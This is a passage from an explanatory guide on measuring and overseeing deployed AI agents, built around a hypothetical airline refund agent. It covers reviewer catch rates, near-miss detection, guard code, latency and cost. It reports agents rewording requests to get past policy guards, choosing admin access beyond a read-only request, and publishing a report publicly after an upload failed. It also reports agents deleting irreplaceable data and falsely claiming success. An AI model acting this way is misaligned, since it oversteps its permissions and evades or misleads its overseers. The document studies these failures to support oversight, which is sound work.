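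Part of the problem is what the approval prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt displayed a command without its effect on the files. A refund prompt that reads "refund K7Q2, 1800" has the same defect. A better one would say that the customer cancelled one of two $900 seats and that the agent proposes to pay $1,800. Giving reviewers something to compare may also help. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

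People also take shortcuts when they review finished work. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed the agent had done what its plan said, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. That trust is a particular problem for the airline, because a reviewer who has never seen an unusual fare rule will tend to approve the refund. Approvals will therefore be least informative in the cases where the agent is most likely to need correcting.

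People catch far more than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went too far. They worked for only a few minutes, read plain descriptions and had many bad requests to find, whereas Anthropic's testers had one dangerous command among many routine ones.

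Approval rates also varied widely between actions, which the average does not show. Of Yan's 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven approved a public post about the user's travels. Some of the 30 may have welcomed the call, in which case it breached the instructions but approving it was not a mistake.

Asking people less often didn't necessarily make them more careful. Another 35 participants first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything. Their rules determined which requests they saw, so the groups aren't strictly comparable. Still, an operator that cuts the number of prompts should measure whether users pay closer attention to those that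 remain.

### Planting errors and correcting the rate

The airline can measure its reviewers much as Anthropic measured the testers. It adds false proposals to the review queue, such as a refund for two seats when the customer cancelled one, and its software cancels the payment if a reviewer approves one. The share of false proposals that reviewers reject is their catch rate. The airline leaves these proposals out of its ordinary counts.

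Suppose reviewers reject 20 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 40%, and wrongly reject 1% of good refunds. If *b* is the share of proposals that are bad, *s* the catch rate and *f* the rate of wrong rejections, the rejection rate *r* that the airline observes is

r = s·b + f·(1 − b)

Solving for the bad share gives

b = (r − f) / (s − f) = (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0.01) ≈ 5.1%

About 62 of the 1,200 refunds are therefore bad. The reviewers stop 25 of them and approve 37. They also reject about 11 good refunds, for a total of 36 rejections. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

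Very different agents can produce the same 3.0% figure, as the next table shows. The table holds wrong rejections at 1%, and its lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic's testers.

| Reviewers' catch rate | True share of bad refunds | Bad refunds approved each week |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.1% | 1 |
| 40% | 5.1% | 37 |
| 13.6% | 15.9% | 165 |

The corrected figure is sensitive to errors in its inputs. Chance variation in the 36 rejections alone allows a bad share of about 3% to 8%. Twenty catches in 50 put the catch rate between 28% and 54%, which by itself allows a bad share of 3.8% to 7.5%. The rate of wrong rejections also matters. If reviewers reject 2% of good refunds instead of 1%, the estimated bad share falls to 2.6%. If they reject 3%, the formula gives zero because wrong rejections alone would account for the whole rejection rate.

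Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A refund of $18,000 for a $180 seat is easy to spot and would make the reviewers look better than they are. Since some mistakes are much easier to catch than others, the airline should plant several types and calculate a catch rate for each. At ten planted errors a week, it would take five weeks to collect 50, and separate rates would take longer. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors, particularly if they reuse the same customer details. This method doesn't measure errors in the 4,800 changes that nobody reviews.

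Sending more refunds to staff may be the wrong response to a low catch rate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that this can make oversight less safe, because each extra request uses up attention. Suppose the airline sends all 6,000 changes to the same reviewers, 5.1% of them are bad, and the catch rate falls from 40% to about 12%, the same proportional drop as among Anthropic's testers. Reviewers would now catch about 36 bad changes a week instead of 25. But they would catch only seven of the 62 bad larger refunds, where mistakes cost most, so the airline might well lose more money despite catching more bad changes overall.

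### Reason codes and second review

A reason code is a label that a reviewer picks when overriding the agent, such as "wrong amount", "wrong passenger", "customer not entitled" or "already refunded". The list needs options for overrides that aren't the agent's fault, such as when a customer changes her mind. It should also distinguish refusing a particular amount from refusing any refund, so that software can stop the agent from splitting a refused refund into smaller requests. With codes, the airline can see, for example, that 20 of its 36 rejections were for a wrong amount.

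Hospitals have long used reason codes, with mixed results. Their prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs, and a doctor who disagrees can override the warning. The doctor is overriding a caution rather than an action, so the closest parallel is a reviewer who clicks "approve" on a doubtful refund. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 warnings. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%), so most of the stated reasons amounted to agreeing with the warning. The codes can't show whether the doctors then did what they said or had just picked the most convenient option.

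Finding out whether an override was right takes a second review. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 warnings. The researchers reviewed 496 of the overrides and judged 68.2% appropriate. Many of the other overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often, so the percentage may not hold for other clinicians.

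*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* also checked warnings that doctors had accepted. Only 28 of the 382 cases (7.3%) involved a clinically relevant warning, although the researchers had chosen drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode. When so few warnings are relevant, a doctor who ignores them is usually right, and the habit carries over to the relevant ones.

The airline should likewise give a second reviewer both the rejections and some approvals, with the original decisions hidden. Rechecking the 36 rejections shows how many good refunds the reviewers refused, which gives the 1% in the formula. Rechecking approvals tests the estimate. If 37 of the week's 1,164 approvals are bad, rechecking a random 100 a week should find about 13 bad refunds in four weeks. If the second reviewer finds 30, the planted errors were probably easier to spot than the agent's real ones.

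## Finding near misses

When a reviewer rejects a wrong refund, the override is also a near miss. Near misses that a person or a guard blocked are easy to find because the trace records the refusal.

Lucky actions are harder to find. Suppose the airline gives a full refund to anyone who cancels within 24 hours of booking. A customer asks to cancel and says she booked this morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking. She is telling the truth, so she gets a refund she is entitled to and nobody has reason to complain. But the agent would also have refunded a customer who booked in March and said the same thing.

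### Replaying the policy against the trace

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, a paper from IBM Research, describe a way to find lucky actions automatically. They start from ToolGuard, an earlier tool that turns a written policy into guard code. For the cancellation rule, the method works like this:

1. Before the agent goes into use, a language model reads the policy, works out which tools each rule restricts, and writes a short program for each rule. The program for cancellations fetches the booking, compares its time with the clock, and approves if less than 24 hours have passed.
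2. After a conversation ends, software goes through the trace and stops at each state-changing call. It runs the guard code for that call, with the same booking number the agent used.
3. To reach a decision, the guard code has to look something up, in this case the time of the booking. The software notes which lookup that is.
4. It then searches the earlier part of the trace for the same lookup, or for another that would have returned the same fact. A list of all the customer's bookings with their times would do.
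5. If there is no such lookup, the agent acted without the information the rule depends on.

Formally, let *m* be a state-changing call with its arguments. For each lookup *r* in the guard code for *m*, let RO(*r*) = {ro₁, …, roₖ} be the set of all read-only calls that supply the same information. The call *m* is adequately informed if, for every such *r*, at least one member of RO(*r*) appears in the trace before *m*. The near-miss property NM(*m*) is true exactly when *m* is not adequately informed.

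NM(*m*) doesn't depend on the outcome, so it is also true of an uninformed cancellation that broke the 24-hour rule. Rabinovich and colleagues therefore report near misses only in test runs whose final database matched the expected one. A working airline has no list of expected results, but it can use the guard code to check whether the agent broke the rule or was just lucky. The airline must run the code on the data as it stood at the time of the cancellation, since flights and fares may have changed by the next day.

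The method can't detect an agent that looked up the booking and then misread the date. It also inherits any mistakes in the guard code and leaves out rules about conversation, such as getting the customer's explicit agreement before a change.

### How accurate the search is

Deciding whether two lookups are equivalent is the hard part. Rabinovich and colleagues tried two approaches. In one, a language model searched the trace by reading it directly. In the other, a language model wrote a search program in advance, which a person could inspect and correct. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, half with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent and half with Kimi K2.5, and found near misses in 7% of each half.

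The table compares the searches with those labels. Precision is the share of reported near misses that were real, and recall is the share of real ones that the search found. The first figure in each pair is for the Claude runs and the second for the Kimi runs.

| Search | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Program written by GPT-5.1-Codex | 41%, 35% | 100%, 100% |
| Program written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
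| Direct search by GPT-5.1-Codex | 100%, 100% | 71%, 100% |
| Direct search by Claude Sonnet 4 | 78%, 74% | 78%, 100% |

The program written by Claude Sonnet 4 made no errors, and the researchers used it for their main results. But 7% of 400 is only about 28 near misses, so the program's true recall could be as low as 88%. The researchers also chose this program using the same runs on which it made no errors.

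The other program often failed to detect that an earlier lookup had already supplied the fact, and it put the near-miss rate at 17% and 20% instead of 7%. An airline that installed such a program without labelling a few hundred traces by hand would think its agent had more than twice as many near misses as it did.

### What the search found

Rabinovich and colleagues ran their main test on 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench, a public set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Six models each attempted every task four times, for 200 runs per model. Among runs with at least one state-changing call, the share with a near miss ranged from about 8% to 17%.

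GPT-5 had the highest rate, with 17 near misses in 98 runs (95% confidence interval 11% to 26%). OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had eight in 93 (4% to 16%). The intervals overlap, and they are too narrow because the runs repeat the same 50 tasks, so the ranking of models is not very reliable. Newer models have also replaced most of the six models.

I also distrust the lowest figure, 8.4% for Qwen2.5-72b. The denominator includes every run with a state-changing call, even those that failed, but only successful runs can count as near misses. Qwen made changes in 144 runs and succeeded in at most 78, so its near misses, about 12, are at least 15% of its successes.

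GPT-5 broke the policy least often, in 12% of runs, but had the most near misses. An airline that counts only outright violations could therefore pick the agent that most often skips its checks.

The agents skipped checks most often when changing flights. The policy requires the new flight to be available, but they frequently didn't confirm that it was. They also sent refunds or charges to the payment method on the original booking without checking that it was still listed on the customer's account. The tool they most often failed to use was the flight-status lookup, one of two tools the researchers had added to the benchmark so that every required fact could be looked up.

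### Counting changes instead of tasks

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports higher near-miss rates from the same benchmark. Its system turns a policy into a map of required steps, and a second model gives the agent the next one. The near-miss rate is the share of completed changes that lacked a required lookup, counted only in runs that ended correctly. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the rate fell from 25.4% without guidance to 15.6% with it on airline tasks, and from 47.6% to 34.7% on retail tasks.

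These are percentages of changes, whereas IBM's are percentages of runs. Suppose ten conversations contain 20 changes, and in two of the conversations the agent skips a lookup before each of three changes. The rate is 20% by conversation but 30% by change. If the agent skips only one lookup in each of those two conversations, the rate is still 20% by conversation but 10% by change. PolicyGuide's 25.4% therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is more prone to skip lookups than the models IBM tested. For the airline, counting by change is probably better, because each change can do separate harm.

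The count follows *PolicyGuard* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, in leaving out attempts that a guard blocked. If these were included, a guard that caught an uninformed change would make the near-miss rate look worse. Even with blocked attempts excluded, *PolicyGuard* found that ToolGuard's fixed guard code raised the rate for all three models tested. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 14.7% to 35.5%. Agents had probably responded to a refusal by altering details of the request until the guard accepted it, without doing the missing lookup. An operator that adds a guard should therefore recount the changes that get past it.

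Small differences in counting can also reverse a result. In the 2026 *PolicyGuard* tests, the team's guard lowered GPT-5.4's airline rate from 33.8% to 29.1%. In the later *POLICYGUIDE* tests, the same guard appeared to raise it from 25.4% to 32.5%. The later audit included only runs that ended correctly, which may explain part of the difference. Chance may explain some of the rest.

Wider definitions give much higher figures. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, also counted false statements to customers, ignored preferences and unanswered questions. By that standard, 27% to 78% of successful runs contained a violation, depending on the model and the type of task. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) checked 58 runs with perfect scores and found that 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. One of those rules forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool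 in the same message, which the Claude agent did in 128 of 140 runs. Breaking this rule seldom hurts anyone. The airline can compare its near-miss rate from month to month if it keeps the definition fixed, but it can't learn much by comparing its rate with someone else's.

### Violations spread over several steps

Kang and colleagues' audit found no near misses in telephone-company tasks, but they did not interpret this as a good result. Over half of the telephone company's rules concern the order of steps, compared with about 5% of the airline's, and many of the steps happen on the customer's own phone. For example, after a customer pays an overdue bill, the agent must verify that the bill is marked as paid before telling the customer it is. A check that runs before a state-changing call can't detect what the agent fails to do afterwards.

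Two of the researchers then wrote out the required order of events and checked whole conversations against it. The unguided agent reached the right result in 79 of 160 runs but followed every applicable step in only 28 of those. It therefore broke procedure in 65% of its successes, although an earlier search for missing lookups had found no near misses.

A task as a whole can also break a rule even when every step passes its own check. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways this can happen.

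| What goes wrong | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No step keeps the total | An agent may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 | Keep a running total and check it |
| The amount changes after the check | An insurer refers customers with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The check sees $210,000, and a later document adds $75,000 | Repeat the check just before the decision takes effect |
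| Several steps each remove some evidence | Three problems in an application trigger a senior review. This one has four, but separate steps explain away three | Recount from the original evidence |
| Summaries lose facts | A reviewer approves a file that contains one of the five facts that mattered | Decide again from the original documents |

The paper's examples are invented, and it reports no test of the detector it proposes. The airline could still use the first repair, because a running total for each booking would expose an agent that splits a rejected refund into smaller ones. Kurady and colleagues point out that such a total fails when one customer has several accounts, and that no later check can recover evidence that an earlier step deleted.

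Some violations can't be found in the trace. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of an assistant that shares a folder with a new engineer, as asked. One of the files is restricted to managers and the personnel department, but the assistant can't tell this from the file's name or anything else it can read. In 60 risky cases of this sort, each of five models broke the policy between 54 and 59 times.

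In another of their cases, an assistant reads a document meant for a business partner and then a confidential financial report, and sends the partner a summary of both. Reading either document was harmless. Wu and Gong built a checker that tracks what the agent has read and compares it with a database of who may see what. It was right on 93% of runs, against 69% for a checker that used only the visible text. They gave it a complete database, which few companies have. The airline could face the same problem if an employer bought a passenger's ticket under a contract that sends all refunds to the employer. Unless the replay has access to that contract, a refund to the passenger will look correct.

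### What stopped actions show

In its August 2026 post on automatic approval, Anthropic describes three actions that its automatic check stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, the agent tried to kill processes on about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs.
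- Someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

In each case the agent then found a safer way or asked the user. None of the three users had asked for anything dangerous. The upload is especially informative because the trouble began when the agent tried to work around an ordinary failure. The airline could test what its own agent does when the payment system is down. But Anthropic picked these cases to illustrate a product, and they don't show how often such actions occur.

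Counting every refusal would not give that rate either, because guards also refuse legitimate actions. In the *PolicyGuard* tests, ToolGuard blocked 71% to 79% of attempted changes, although about half of the tasks required a change. All three models completed fewer tasks with ToolGuard than without it. The airline should have someone read a random sample of refusals and decide how many were real near misses. It should also count an agent's repeated attempts at the same forbidden refund as one near miss, because otherwise an agent that retries five times will look five times as dangerous.

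Stopped actions also help estimate how many errors got through. In the earlier example, the airline's reviewers stopped 25 bad refunds a week and approved 37, so they missed about one and a half errors for every near miss they caught. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would miss more than six for every one they caught.

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm that nobody stopped in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A model graded the sessions, scoring each harmful action from 0 to 10 for severity and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7, such as deleting rows from a live database. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tried.

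But the post doesn't give the proportion of sessions flagged in each mode. If the safety systems flag one session in 1,000 under manual approval, serious unrequested harm would appear in 6.3 of every 100,000 sessions. If they flag 2.6 in 1,000 under the automatic check, the rate would be almost the same, about 6.2 in 100,000. The automatic check could have a higher flag rate if the systems also flag sessions in which it blocked something dangerous and no harm occurred.

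Users may also have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The sample includes only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Anthropic does not report having a person check the model's grades. Assigning users to a mode at random and grading a random sample of all their sessions would avoid most of these problems.

### Grading a near miss

An airline that replays its policy every night may find hundreds of near misses a week, far more than anyone can investigate. It can rank them by the worst realistic outcome, whether the airline could have undone it, and how many barriers remained.

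| Event | Worst likely result | Could the airline undo it? | Remaining barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer rejects a $3,600 refund on a $360 booking | $3,240 overpaid | Usually | The payment system's limit |
| A reviewer rejects an $1,800 refund for one of two $900 seats | $900 overpaid | Usually | None |
| The agent charges the right baggage fee without looking up the free allowance | $50 overcharged | Yes | None |
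| The agent cancels four seats on a full flight without checking who is asking, and the request turns out to be genuine | A family loses seats that the airline has since resold | No | None |

The cancelled seats should come first, even though nobody lost anything. The $900 refund should come before the $3,600 one, because the payment system would have stopped the larger refund. The baggage fee can wait, unless the agent skips that lookup thousands of times a week.

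A barrier should count only if it works and is independent of the others. Reviewers who catch 40% of errors are a weak barrier. Two automatic checks that run on the same model may fail on the same cases, so they give less protection than two that work differently.

Anthropic's severity scale combines damage and reversibility in one number. A score of 0 means a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 means irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The airline would do better to score damage and reversibility separately, even though a single number is convenient for sorting. A $5,000 overpayment to a business customer is serious but easy to reverse, whereas cancelling a passenger's seat on the last flight before a funeral can't be put right, even if little money is lost.

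Irreversible harm is common enough among agents' mistakes to be worth recording separately. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, audited 2,518 runs on programming, computer-use and science tasks and found 65 unsafe actions, some of them in runs that had passed their tests. Seventy-five percent of the unsafe actions were irreversible, and in 97% the agent had not acknowledged any risk. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the test still scored the task as solved. The deletion was an accident rather than a near miss, which is a reason to check what an agent did before classifying a successful task as either.

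### Reports from people

Software finds only the kinds of near miss that someone has written a search for. People notice others but may not report them if they expect to get into trouble for it.

Aviation learned the value of sharing near misses from an accident. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and others in the United States have been able to report such events to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do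 not cover crimes or accidents.

These reports explain how an event came about, which a record of the aircraft's movements can't do on its own. The airline's staff could write similar reports about its agent. A reviewer may notice that she nearly approved a wrong refund because the screen showed the total for both seats in large type. A call-centre worker may have been fixing the same kind of booking for weeks without telling anyone. Neither will say much if mistakes count against them in their appraisals, so the reports should go to someone who doesn't manage them.

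However, reports are a poor measure of how often near misses occur. If reports double in the month after a training session, staff may just have learned where to send them. The airline should use reports to discover new kinds of near miss, then write a search for each kind to measure how often it occurs. Each kind can also become a test case for later versions of the agent.

### Why there is no fixed ratio to accidents

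Estimating accidents from near misses with a fixed ratio may be unreliable. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, wrote that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety programmes adopted these figures and assumed that cutting small accidents would cut serious ones in proportion.

Critics object that nobody can check Heinrich's original records, and that minor and serious accidents often have different causes. Handrails prevent falls but don't reduce pressure in a chemical tank. BP's Texas City refinery had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion there killed 15 workers in 2005. Similarly, an airline could eliminate skipped baggage lookups without making wrongful cancellations any less likely.

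With an agent, the ratio also depends on how often customers misstate the facts. Suppose the agent skips a required check on 8% of 5,000 of the airline's changes (a little less than a week's worth), or 400 changes. If 1% of customers misstate the facts, about four of the 400 changes will be wrongful and 396 will be lucky, or 99 lucky changes for every wrongful one. If 5% misstate them, about 20 will be wrongful and 380 lucky, and the ratio falls to 19 to one, though the agent behaved the same way in both cases.

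This calculation assumes that a misstatement always makes the change wrongful, and that customers are as honest in unchecked cases as in others. The second assumption may stop holding once customers learn that the agent accepts whatever they say about when they booked, because dishonest customers will then have a reason to lie. The airline should therefore keep measuring the share of misstatements, which it can do by having its software look up the facts after each unchecked change.

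### When nothing serious has happened

Suppose the airline checks 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no serious harm. The true rate could still be above zero. If serious harm occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

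Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the number of cases checked. At 10,000 conversations a week, a rate of 0.1% would mean ten cases of serious harm a week. To bring the limit down to one a week, the airline would have to check all of its traffic for three weeks, or 30,000 conversations, and find no cases.

The rule also holds only if the check detects every case of serious harm. If it detects only half, the limit doubles to 20 a week. Rahman and colleagues found that a simple keyword scan missed 77% of the unsafe actions in their audit. If a check missed that share of serious harm, a clean result from 3,000 conversations would still be compatible with about 43 cases a week.

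## Measuring latency, stalls and cost

Delays are easier to find than near misses because every span in a trace has a start and an end time. The airline can use those times to take four measurements, shown here for the $360 refund.

| Measure | What it covers | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first response | From the customer's message to the first words on her screen | About 6.5 seconds |
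| Time per step | One model call or tool call | 0.5 to 1.7 seconds |
| Time to completed task | From the request to the finished result | 8 seconds, though the amount was wrong |
| Time waiting for a person | From the agent's question or approval request to the answer | None |

Time to first response is the easiest measure to improve without helping users. If the agent writes "Let me check that" after one second, the measure falls from 6.5 seconds to one, but the refund takes just as long.

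### Medians, percentiles and the slow tail

Half of all tasks finish within the median time, and 95% finish within the 95th percentile. Suppose 98 refunds take eight seconds each and two take five minutes. The average is about 14 seconds, which no customer experienced. The median is eight seconds and the 99th percentile is five minutes, so together they describe both groups.

Latency in real agents has a long tail of this kind. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers, themselves included, used the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. The median request took 38 seconds and the average was 4.3 minutes. One request in ten took more than 6.4 minutes, and one in a hundred took more than 43.9 minutes.

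High percentiles need a lot of data. With 10,000 conversations a week, the airline's 99.9th percentile depends on the ten slowest, so it will vary a lot from week to week. The airline also has to calculate the weekly percentile from the individual times, because averaging seven daily percentiles doesn't give the weekly one.

Small delays add up across steps. If each of 12 successive steps is fast 98% of the time, and the steps are independent, the share of tasks with at least one slow step is

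1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5%

If each of a task's 12 steps is slow 2% of the time, independently of the others, about one customer in five will run into a delay, even though the chart for any single step looks fine. To keep the share of affected tasks at 5%, each step would have to be fast about 99.6% of the time. Real steps are seldom independent, since an overloaded database may slow every lookup in the same conversation. If all 12 steps were always slow together, only 2% of tasks would be affected, but those tasks would be very slow.

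### Where the time goes

The refund took eight seconds, of which the four model calls took 6.2, the three tool calls 1.7 and the approval check 0.1. A database twice as fast would have saved a quarter of a second.

Other agents divide their time differently. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model took 71% to 98% of the running time on a set of benchmarks. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model took only 40% to 45% on programming tasks, and starting up the agent and its container took another 31% to 48%. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), an agent that operates a desktop computer spent over 70% of its time on the simulated desktop. An operator therefore has to measure its own agent before paying for a faster model.

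Some of the variation comes from differences in what researchers timed. The first version of *DynAMO* (2026) reported tool time as zero because nobody had timed the tools. After reviewers objected, a revised version added realistic delays, and the figure rose to 9%.

A few slow calls can account for most of the tool time. Zhu and colleagues found that calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. *SPORK* (2026) reports a median tool call of 1.19 seconds and a 95th percentile of 70 seconds on one set of web-research tasks. In either case, speeding up the typical call would barely reduce total tool time.

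A call that appears successful can include failed attempts. Suppose the software that contacts the fare-rules system times out twice, after five seconds each time, then gets an answer in half a second on the third attempt. If it records all three attempts as one span, the trace shows a successful call that took 10.5 seconds. A separate span for each attempt lets the airline see the two failures. Guards also need their own spans, especially if they run on a second model, because that adds a model call to every action they check.

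Zhu and colleagues attribute 59.8% of the time within a request to tools and 41.0% to the model. These shares can add up to more than 100% when steps overlap. If an agent makes two lookups at once, for example, only the slower one delays the customer.

Waiting for people can take up most of a session. Developers' pauses between messages made up 92.3% of the time in the sessions Zhu and colleagues studied, mostly because people left sessions open for hours or days. Even with each pause capped at an hour, the share was 64.3%. Waits for approval are harder to spot because they may be counted as tool time. For Codex, 18.6% of the time around tool calls fell outside the tools' own running time. This extra time was 0.13 seconds for the median call but ten seconds at the 99th percentile, and the researchers suspect that approvals explain the longest gaps.

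If the airline's reviewers take 20 minutes over each of the 1,200 larger refunds, the average time for all 6,000 changes is about four minutes, although four out of five finish in eight seconds. The airline should report the two groups separately. It should also check very short reviews, because someone who approves an $1,800 refund in two seconds probably hasn't compared it with the booking.

### Loops and repeated failures

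An agent that appears stalled may still be calling models or tools in a loop. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep making such calls without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 of these loops in 47 projects. In one project, Bisheng, the program keeps calling the model as long as each response contains a web search request, and adds each exchange to the history it sends with the next call. The loop has no limit on rounds or time, so it ends only when a response contains no search request. The study examined code rather than live use, so it doesn't measure how often such loops fail to stop in practice.

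Popular agent frameworks already offer step limits, but Hou and colleagues explain that developers leave them out, set them too high or put them in the wrong place. For example, a 20-step limit on the airline's main agent does not stop a sub-agent from retrying the same refund forever within one of those steps.

Software can look for two simple patterns while the agent runs. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) defines a repeated call as one with the same tool name and arguments as the previous call. It also looks for two recent failures with the same error and no real attempt at recovery in between. Both rules need exceptions. Codex often calls the same tool again to wait for a command to finish, and an airline agent might reasonably check a payment's status three times. Aimless exploration is harder to detect with a fixed rule, since what counts as aimless depends on the task.

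Unusually long runs are a weaker warning sign. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed programming runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *SciAgentGym* (2026) reports that a small model averaged 16.55 tool calls on scientific problems and got 23.4% right, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and got 41.3% right. But the correlation between tool use and success across that study was only −0.18.

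Run length may become a less useful sign of failure as models improve. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 computer tasks. The weaker one reached the 100-step limit on 147 of them, and 15 of those runs were still correct. The stronger one tended to stop early and claim success even when it had failed. An alarm for long runs would catch many of the weaker agent's failures but few of the stronger one's.

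### Cost per completed task

Loops get expensive quickly because the agent usually sends the model the whole history again at each step. If the history starts at *s* tokens and each call adds *a*, the total input over *n* calls is

T(n) = n·s + a·n(n − 1)/2

If an agent starts with a history of 5,000 tokens and each call adds 1,000, four calls use 26,000 input tokens in total and 40 calls use 980,000, almost 38 times as many. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, cached history was priced at about a tenth of the rate for new text, but rereading it still made up 59.5% of the estimated cost.

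Failed runs often cost more than completed ones. On the single software task in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. The study reports the cost of completed runs, the completion rate and the cost of failures separately, because an average over successes and failures describes neither. An operator can also track its total spending divided by the number of completed tasks.

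| | Ordinary week | Bad week |
|---|---|---|
| Completed conversations | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Failed conversations | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total spending | $1,100 | $1,200 |
| Average cost of a completed conversation | 10.0 cents | 10.0 cents |
| Total spending per completed conversation | 12.2 cents | 15.0 cents |

Total spending rises by only 9%, which a busy week could explain, but spending per completed conversation rises by 23%. The second figure is reliable only if the airline correctly judges which conversations were completed. Counting the mistaken $360 refund as a completed conversation would make the figure too low.

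An agent's high cost can come from useful work as well as waste. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a model mark text it judged unnecessary, such as restated instructions, polite padding and repeated lookups of unchanged data. They treated failed explorations separately, since a search that leads nowhere may have been sensible at the time. Removing the marked text while the agent was running cut its reasoning by 41% to 46% and mostly preserved its results. In another test, removing it after the first turn lowered the share of solved tasks on one benchmark from 75.3% to 65.6%, so some of the marked text was useful.

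Customers can also raise costs by pausing. If a customer leaves to find her passport and comes back after the cache has expired, the next model call has to process the whole conversation again at the higher price.

### How long people will wait

Developers mostly don't treat speed as urgent. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% of deployed systems were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 15 had agents that could work in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches. The other five needed answers in real time, and for the voice agents among them, delay was the main obstacle to deployment. The 66% figure is based on 53 answers, so the true share is plausibly between about 53% and 77%. It also reflects what developers considered tolerable, and their users may disagree.

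Experiments on users give mixed results. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) assigned 240 people to a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer. The delay didn't measurably change how people used the chatbot or how far they trusted it. Those who waited two seconds rated the thoughtfulness of the answers at 5.76 out of 7, compared with about 6.1 in the slower groups. Many people who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the system was thinking, though some suspected a technical fault. The participants were being paid to finish their tasks, so few had reason to quit.

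*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that people were less patient. Of 54 participants, 31 liked the agent that replied in 1.5 seconds best, and 33 disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds. Longer delays also reduced trust and willingness to continue. Pauses can evidently be awkward in a conversation even if they seem thoughtful in a written chat.

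*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined whether people leave when they are free to, using 324,029 conversations on a French government site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. Slow answers are often long answers to hard questions, so the study used days when congestion at a provider delayed answers for reasons unrelated to the question. Doubling the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. Typical waits of up to 40 seconds made almost no difference. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where the median wait was 111 seconds, the drop was 3.6 points.

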